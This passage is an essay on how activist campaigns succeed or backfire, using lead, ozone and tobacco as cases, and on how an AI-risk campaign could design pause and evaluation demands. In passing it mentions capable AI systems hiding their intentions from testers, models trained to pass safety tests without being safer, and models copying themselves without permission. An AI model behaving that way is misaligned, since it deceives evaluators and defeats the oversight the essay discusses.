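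If a critic described the ten campaigns out of 1,000 that went most wrong, the list would look the same whether 10 or 500 campaigns had backfired. Successes are also easy to forget, because people rarely think about a danger that has gone. Hirschman noticed that welcome side effects similarly get little attention because nobody has to deal with them urgently.

Karpf objects that critics even choose the wrong failures. Officials often ban plastic straws to placate activists who asked for something much bigger, and critics then mock the activists for caring about straws. He would judge American environmentalists by the major policies they won. That is fairer, though it doesn't always favour them, since one of those policies, the National Environmental Policy Act, now delays solar and wind farms.

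### Lead, ozone and cigarettes

The three campaigns below show how much a successful campaign can achieve. They are famous successes, so they are no better than a list of failures for estimating how often campaigns work.

Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for failing to act, and the agency set limits in 1973. Between 1976 and 1980 lead use in American petrol fell by about half, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37%. The typical level in young children has since fallen by more than 90%, partly because of limits on lead in paint and food cans.

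American activists deserve only part of the credit. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from 1975, so oil companies would have had to sell unleaded petrol anyway. The lawsuit probably did more to reduce lead in the petrol that older cars used. Campaigners' influence is clearer in Britain. The Campaign for Lead-Free Air began in 1982 and publicised a leaked letter in which the government's chief medical officer warned that lead was harming children. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended unleaded petrol, and ministers agreed the same day. One substitute for lead, MTBE, later polluted groundwater in the United States but did far less damage than lead had.

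In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned for a ban on CFCs in spray cans that year, many Americans stopped buying them, and the government banned most of these uses in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. In Britain, Friends of the Earth prepared a boycott of spray cans, and in February 1988 the largest manufacturers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1989.

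Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty controls. In 2016 Susan Solomon and colleagues found that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000. Activists probably mattered most in the fight over spray cans. By 1987 the scientific evidence and chemical companies' prospect of selling substitutes mattered at least as much as activism. Many of those substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them. But CFCs warm the planet even more, so the switch still helped the climate.

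The campaign against smoking is the largest of these cases. Theodore Holford and colleagues compared actual smoking in the United States with what would have happened if the trends from before 1964 had continued. They estimated that between 1964 and 2012 tobacco control prevented 8 million early deaths, while smoking caused 17.7 million. The 8 million includes the effects of medical advice, news reports and taxes, so activists alone achieved far less.

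California provides better evidence of what activists did. In 1988, despite heavy spending by the tobacco industry, health groups won a ballot measure that added 25 cents to the price of a packet of cigarettes and paid for anti-smoking programmes. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz estimated that California had 33,300 fewer deaths from heart disease between 1989 and 1997 than earlier trends predicted. Glantz was a prominent anti-smoking campaigner, but the study's comparison with other states is reasonable.

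This movement also had a victory that seemed to backfire. In 1967 a lawyer, John Banzhaf, persuaded American regulators to make broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements give free airtime to warnings about smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% over the next three years. Congress then banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from January 1971. Most of the free warnings disappeared too, and by 1973 consumption had risen by about 4%. A critic writing that year could have counted the ban as a mistake by activists, but consumption soon began a decline that has lasted for decades.

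### How often do campaigns backfire?

No study appears to give the share of all campaigns that leave their own target worse off. To work it out, researchers would need a list of campaigns not chosen for their results, and an estimate of what would have happened without each one.

The sociologist William Gamson came closest to producing such a list. For a 1975 book, he sampled 53 American protest groups that had formed between 1800 and 1945, including obscure ones. About half won new benefits for the people they represented, and 22 collapsed without winning benefits or recognition. But Gamson had no category for groups that made things worse, so some of the 22 may have done harm. He also didn't estimate what would have happened without the groups, so some of the benefits may have come anyway.

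Crime prevention offers a rough comparison, because researchers in that field often test programmes against a control group. Brandon Welsh and Michael Rocque reviewed 574 such tests in 2014 and found 22 with harmful effects, or about 4%. The rate for activism could easily be higher, because campaigns face opponents who fight back and often seek laws that nobody has tried on a small scale. It could also be lower, because many campaigns are too weak to change anything.

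Without a base rate, the evidence supports saying that movements sometimes bring about the opposite of what they want, but not that they tend to. To show that they tend to, somebody would have to draw a random sample of campaigns and find that they backfire more often than comparable projects by companies and governments. The evidence also doesn't support assuming that a sincere campaign is safe.

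## How could an AI risk campaign lower its chance of doing harm?

Campaigners decide what to demand, when to press for it, how to argue, whom to join and how to behave. Each decision affects their chance of doing harm, though they can't look up what that chance is. People who are equally worried about AI disagree about most of these decisions.

### National or international?

A pause in one country could move the work elsewhere, so most advocates want an international one, which is much harder to get. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked possible agreements between the United States and its rivals by difficulty (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). He put a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest, followed by testing models before release, a "speed limit" on AI that builds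 improved versions of itself, and finally a full slowdown or pause. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the cooperation that any slowdown needs "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported similar doubts among experts.

One compromise is a law or treaty that takes effect only when enough others have joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed 11 ratifications from countries that together used two-thirds of the chemicals it controlled, and it took effect within 16 months. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries, so any one of them can block it, and several have. An AI treaty could start once countries with, say, nine-tenths of the world's advanced chips had ratified it. Until then it would have no effect, which won't satisfy anyone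 who expects a catastrophe within two years.

### Fixed-term or open-ended?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate the whole economy, warned that a temporary AI pause could become permanent. He compared moratoria that governments or scientists soon lifted with others that became lasting bans. The table lists his examples and their outcomes.

| Moratorium | What happened next |
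|---|---|
| Some experiments that combine DNA from different species, 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed most of the work |
| US health reports from home genetic tests, 2013 | Regulators allowed some again from 2015, after the company supplied evidence |
| US funding for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Ended in 2017 with a new review system, but the government ordered another halt in 2025 |
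| Nuclear tests, 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and a treaty banned all but underground tests in 1963 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Many countries still ban them |
| Eight German reactors, three months from March 2011 | They never restarted |

Barnett counted the halt in nuclear testing among the moratoria that lasted, but it collapsed two years before the treaty. The other examples suggest that a moratorium is more likely to end when somebody badly wants to resume the work and there is a test they can pass, such as showing that a laboratory can contain its microbes. Both were true of the three that ended. Among those that lasted, few people were pressing to clone humans, and no safety evidence would have satisfied German opponents of nuclear power.

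AI has only the first of these features. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake would press to resume development, but there is no agreed way to show that a very capable system is safe, and such a system might hide its intentions from testers. Barnett therefore expected officials to keep extending a pause. He also expected them to grow more afraid of lifting it as unused chips piled up, because developers could then use those chips to make a sudden leap. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years.

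Barnett thought a pause that long would need very intrusive policing, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. He cited estimates that the price of computing halves every two to three years, and that better algorithms for image recognition halved the computing needed for a given result about every nine months. If both trends continued during a pause, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $250,000 after five years, and inspectors could hardly watch everyone able to pay that. If computing got cheaper but algorithms didn't improve, the run would cost about $25 million. A pause would probably slow work on algorithms too, but Barnett pointed out that small teams do much of that work. He feared that a pause of more than a few decades would require a worldwide police state.

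Advocates replied that countries would sooner abandon a pause than live under such a regime. That answers the fear of tyranny well, but it also means the pause might not last. Advocates also said they would keep strict rules permanently but allow particular kinds of AI once experts had found them safe. A PauseAI supporter has argued that the preparation for a pause matters more than its length. Even a five-minute pause, if international and enforced, would mean that governments had learned to find the relevant data centres, check what was happening in them and agree on what to do.

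Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, so he and many advocates disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. But some demands go beyond a pause. On 23 September 2026, lawmakers led by Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence and a new government department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

A pause that lapses after two years unless governments renew it would lower the risk Barnett describes, but companies could stockpile chips while they wait for it to end. PauseAI's condition, that developers must first prove their systems safe, is harder to defend, because the pause would never end if no proof is possible. Aviation and nuclear regulators set a maximum acceptable risk and ask for evidence, rather than proof, that a design stays below it.

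### Now, or when something happens?

Campaigners can also ask for a halt that begins only when a stated condition is met, such as when a model can copy itself to other computers without permission. This is easier to win than an immediate halt, because a company that thinks the danger is imaginary loses nothing by agreeing. In a debate that Eevee🔹 opened with *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024), Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause, objected that AI had arguably already crossed many lines that people had called unacceptable, without any consequence. A stated condition is therefore of little use unless the law also specifies who decides that a model has met it and what they must then do.

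Numerical thresholds go out of date quickly. PauseAI once proposed on its website that training runs above a certain size, such as one billion parameters, should require approval. It also proposed banning models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unless their safety could be guaranteed. Many harmless models soon exceeded both thresholds, and critics used the figures to make the group look unreasonable. Naming a body that could change the numbers would have been safer.

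### Campaign now or wait for an accident?

Some people who would like a pause think it is too early to campaign for one. They worry that campaigners will use up their credibility before a serious accident makes politicians willing to act. They point out that OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because of possible misuse, and that the 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Many people now regard both as false alarms. They think campaigners should start with modest requests that are hard to attack, such as safety reports, and call for a pause later.

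The opposing view is that an accident makes politicians want to act but doesn't determine which policy they choose. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and his bill was in trouble when news spread in 1962 that the drug thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Congress passed a version of the bill within months. The law's best-known rule required companies to prove that new drugs work. Kefauver had already planned this rule, and it had little to do with why thalidomide was dangerous. Politicians in a hurry pass whatever proposal is ready, whether or not it addresses the cause of the accident. Germany's quick return to its old nuclear deadline after Fukushima suggests the same, so campaigners need to have a proposal ready early and make sure it is a good one.

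Events in 2026 count against waiting for a disaster before campaigning. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged the American government to slow development (MediaPost, *AI Innovators Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry*, 2026). In September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). There had been alarming incidents but no disaster, so campaigners who were waiting for one would have been unprepared.

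A movement also may not have a fixed amount of credibility that campaigning uses up. Groups often grow by campaigning, and officials can get used to an idea they first thought absurd. But a group does lose credibility when it predicts something by a certain date and is wrong. It can press its demand today without saying that disaster will strike by a particular year.

### Say what the alternative is

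*The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz, 2020) provides some early evidence on how to argue about AI. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, the researchers gave about 500 Americans with management experience two invented business cases, one about using an algorithm to hire staff and the other about using one to approve loans. Each case revealed that the algorithm treated men and women unequally.

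Before the second case, a third of the managers read a fatalistic article saying that nobody can fully rid AI of bias. Another third read an article that compared biased algorithms with human decision-makers, who may be worse. The rest read nothing. The fatalistic article lowered managers' willingness to recommend the algorithm by 0.28 standard deviations, and the comparison raised it by 0.19. The articles had opposite, though fairly small, effects even though both said that algorithms are biased.

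Managers who had read the fatalistic article also thought lawsuits and bad publicity were more likely, which probably explains much of their reluctance. They preferred to leave the decisions to people, although the cases came from real studies in which the algorithm reduced the disparities. They remained reluctant when they imagined that engineers had spent six more months on the problem. Some results suggest that these managers were also less interested in finding out how well humans did. A fairness campaign that persuades a company to leave the decisions to people in such cases can make women and minorities worse off.

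In a second experiment, managers read an expert's report for or against the algorithm. Some saw a version that repeated the same claims in mathematical notation and came from a physicist instead of a sociologist. The mathematics added no argument, but it made both the favourable and the critical reports more persuasive. When campaigners quote exact probabilities of extinction, the precision can likewise persuade people without giving them any better reason to believe the claim.

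The managers were deciding invented cases online, and the articles were about bias, so the results may not apply to warnings about catastrophe. A fatalistic message also works if the aim is to make everyone abandon a technology, but AI risk campaigners mostly want to stop a few very advanced systems. If they say that AI can never be trusted, they may persuade a cautious hospital to drop a useful diagnostic tool while the companies that worry them carry on. They can avoid this by saying which systems they want to stop and what people would use instead.

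### Joining other opponents of AI

A campaign focused only on catastrophe attracts few people. Many more people fear for their jobs, live near data centres, or are artists whose work companies used to train AI, and in message trials their concerns moved people more than extinction did. Wachter has suggested limiting data centres' electricity and water as one way to slow AI, and nearby residents might support those limits for their own reasons.

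In the 2024 debate, Matrice Jacobine argued that such alliances would pull the movement towards the wrong policies. Artists care about image generators, which are not seen as an existential risk. Stricter copyright rules could also help the largest companies, which can afford to license data, and hurt independent research groups that rely on open collections. Colbourn answered that a pause would help every cause opposed to AI. Jacobine replied that stopping only the largest language models would do almost nothing for people who object to existing products. Another participant, Yanni Kyriacos, had met the head of an Australian voice actors' association and found that they agreed on many things, including the need for a government AI safety institute.

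Allies may agree on one measure and disagree about the next. In June 2026 a draft federal law called the Great American AI Act would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Someone worried only about catastrophe might have supported the bill anyway, and a union that relied on state laws to protect its members could reasonably have seen that support as a betrayal.

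A written demand is therefore a safer basis for an alliance than general dislike of AI. Before joining, each group can ask what the other would settle for. If residents would drop their opposition once a company paid for a new power line, the alliance will last only until the company offers to pay.

### Conduct

Non-violence is the easiest choice to justify. Violence is wrong in itself, has lost movements votes, and gives ministers a reason to restrict everyone's protests. Organisers can't control every supporter, but they can train stewards, expel people who make threats and warn the police, as Stop AI said it did in 2025.

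Whether to use peaceful disruption is a harder question. Blockades are riskier for a movement that the public hardly knows, though some activists say annoying the public doesn't matter as long as people still support the cause. PauseAI's rule against breaking the law is sensible for a group that also wants meetings with legislators.

Campaigns also get facts wrong. In 1995 Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic, and said it held 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell gave in to a boycott that June. In September Greenpeace admitted that its measurement was wrong and apologised. Independent inspectors later put the figure at roughly 75 to 100 tonnes. The apology was embarrassing, but it didn't undo the victory, and in 1998 European governments banned the dumping of steel oil platforms at sea. Greenpeace would have done better still to check the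 number before the boycott.

Critics need the same discipline. Marcus Abramovitch wrote in the 2024 debate that PauseAI protesters had called Sam Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When others asked for evidence, he found a video of protesters calling Amodei "reckless" and admitted that he might have misremembered. A campaign can more easily ask others for that kind of honesty if it keeps a public list of its own corrections.

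### Four questions to ask of any demand

The failures described so far suggest four questions that a campaign can put to each of its demands before making it:

1. What would replace the activity it restricts?
2. Who would gain from the rule?
3. What would show that it was backfiring?
4. How could people revise it?

An international pause and mandatory independent evaluation were both live demands in 2026, and they do very differently on these questions.

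### An international pause

More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI (the most capable models), according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

If companies stopped training such models, the most worrying replacement would be secret military research, and a treaty that exempted military work would permit it. One critic of PauseAI guessed that defence laboratories would overtake the paused companies in about three years, and that no further pause would then be possible because governments would refuse to let anyone inspect those laboratories. Another forum user thought that small secret teams would be much less dangerous than today's researchers, because they couldn't share discoveries or sell products. That may be true of a hidden start-up, but the argument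 is weaker for a government with its own data centres.

A freeze on AI development would benefit the companies already ahead, since they could keep selling their existing models without fear of a better rival. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that the American executives who called for a slowdown really wanted to keep their dominance of the market. The newspaper has its own reasons for saying so, but any country that trails would ask why it should agree to stay behind. A treaty might have to offer these countries something in return, such as access to existing models.

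Signs that a pause was backfiring would include chip orders that stayed high after training had supposedly stopped, data centres using more electricity than their declared work required, and leading researchers who suddenly stopped publishing. Campaigners should also watch whether spending on safety research rose during the pause. If it didn't, much of the pause's benefit would be missing even if every country complied.

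Revision is the weakest point, because treaties are slow to change. The Montreal Protocol avoided this delay by letting a large majority of its members vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covered, without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could similarly let a technical body adjust the size of permitted training runs. It could also expire after a fixed time unless members renewed it.

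### Mandatory independent evaluation

This demand would make developers let outsiders test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as their own employees (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that until such commitments are firm and public, the arrangement is voluntary and under the company's control. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would instead require independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk by law, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

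Massachusetts could act sooner. In July, its Senate voted for an economic development bill that would require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk, but the House passed the bill without that requirement. The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

Requiring evaluations doesn't directly stop any activity, so there is less activity to displace. But if the law covers only models that a company releases, the company can avoid the tests by keeping a model for internal use. It can also train models to do well on the tests without making them safer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to.

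In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei now wants the law to require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law would guarantee evaluators a market and might give large developers a say in the standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's wider plan because a few powerful companies in one country would agree on common standards and on how fast the technology should advance. When companies support the rule, it matters more who chooses and pays the evaluators.

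The best evidence on whether auditors favor whoever pays them comes from Gujarat in India, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some plants randomly assigned auditors instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether an AI system is dangerous, so AI evaluators could probably favor whoever paid them even more easily.

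Evaluation would be backfiring if evaluators almost never found anything serious, if those who did lost their contracts, or if serious incidents involved models that had passed. Another bad sign would be companies citing a passed test as a reason to block stricter laws, as cigarette makers cited the warning on their packets when smokers sued. An ordinary law is easier to revise than a treaty, unless it also stops the states from trying something better, so any override of state law should have an expiry date.

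Evaluation does better on all four questions, but it might not prevent a catastrophe. Colbourn argued that registries, tests and security standards achieve little unless a bad result stops development. Abramovitch had made the opposite complaint, that a pause without such measures gains nothing beyond the delay. The two demands are more compatible than either critic allowed. A mandatory test that halts development when a model fails is a pause with a stated trigger, and evaluators who have worked inside AI companies would know how to check compliance with a treaty. A campaign could ask for such tests in its own country now while it argues for an international agreement.

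### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI is developing much faster than any technology discussed so far. Amodei wrote in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. This speed makes delay riskier for campaigners, because a law that takes five years may arrive too late. It also makes their mistakes harder to fix. Americans had about fifty years to notice what environmental review was doing to clean energy, but a badly written AI law could do most of its harm before anyone amended it. Short expiry dates are therefore more useful for AI laws than they were for nuclear power.

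AI also has very few leading developers. That makes a pause easier to check, but it also makes it easier for a single company to undo the pause and for the companies to shape the rules together. If cheaper training lets hundreds of groups catch up, a pause will no longer be easier to check.

The largest difference is that some of the harm from AI might be irreversible. People who lost years to the ban on Golden Rice could still plant it later, but nobody could undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. That strengthens the case for delay and for campaigning before the evidence is complete. But a campaign could do irreversible harm too. If it slowed careful developers enough for a reckless one to build superintelligence first, there might be no chance to correct the mistake. Barnett's lasting police state would be another irreversible harm, though a much less likely one. The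 possibility of irreversible harm therefore doesn't favour every measure that slows AI, and it is a reason to avoid restrictions that bind only the most careful developers.

### The risk of not campaigning

Barnett would reject a five-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by only 0.001 percentage points, because AI could save many lives in that time. If the delay cut the risk by 10 points, he would consider supporting PauseAI. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 points. If AI would prevent every death, the delay would have to lower the risk by nearly 4 points.

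This calculation includes only people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. The calculation also leaves out other benefits of AI, such as greater wealth, and including them would raise the threshold. But most of the disagreement is about how much a delay would reduce the risk, which depends on whether other developers also stop and whether researchers use the time well.

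The threshold doesn't depend on how likely a campaign is to win, because a low chance of success reduces the expected costs and benefits of delay by the same proportion. It doesn't reduce the harm the campaign does directly, so even a small movement has a strong reason to be careful about how it acts.

Staying quiet also has drawbacks. The AI industry will lobby whether or not anyone opposes it, and in September several of its leaders said they wanted to slow down but needed governments or competitors to act too. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed similar calls from world leaders at the United Nations but said the urgency required practical solutions. If people who fear a catastrophe don't propose any, the companies will write most of the proposals.

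Someone who thinks the danger from AI is negligible will see even a well-run campaign for a pause as a waste or worse. But for someone who thinks there is a chance of several per cent that AI will kill everyone, and that careful rules could remove much of that risk, not campaigning is much riskier than campaigning carefully. That doesn't excuse campaigning badly, because most precautions, such as adding an expiry date to a bill or checking a number before publishing it, are easy to take.
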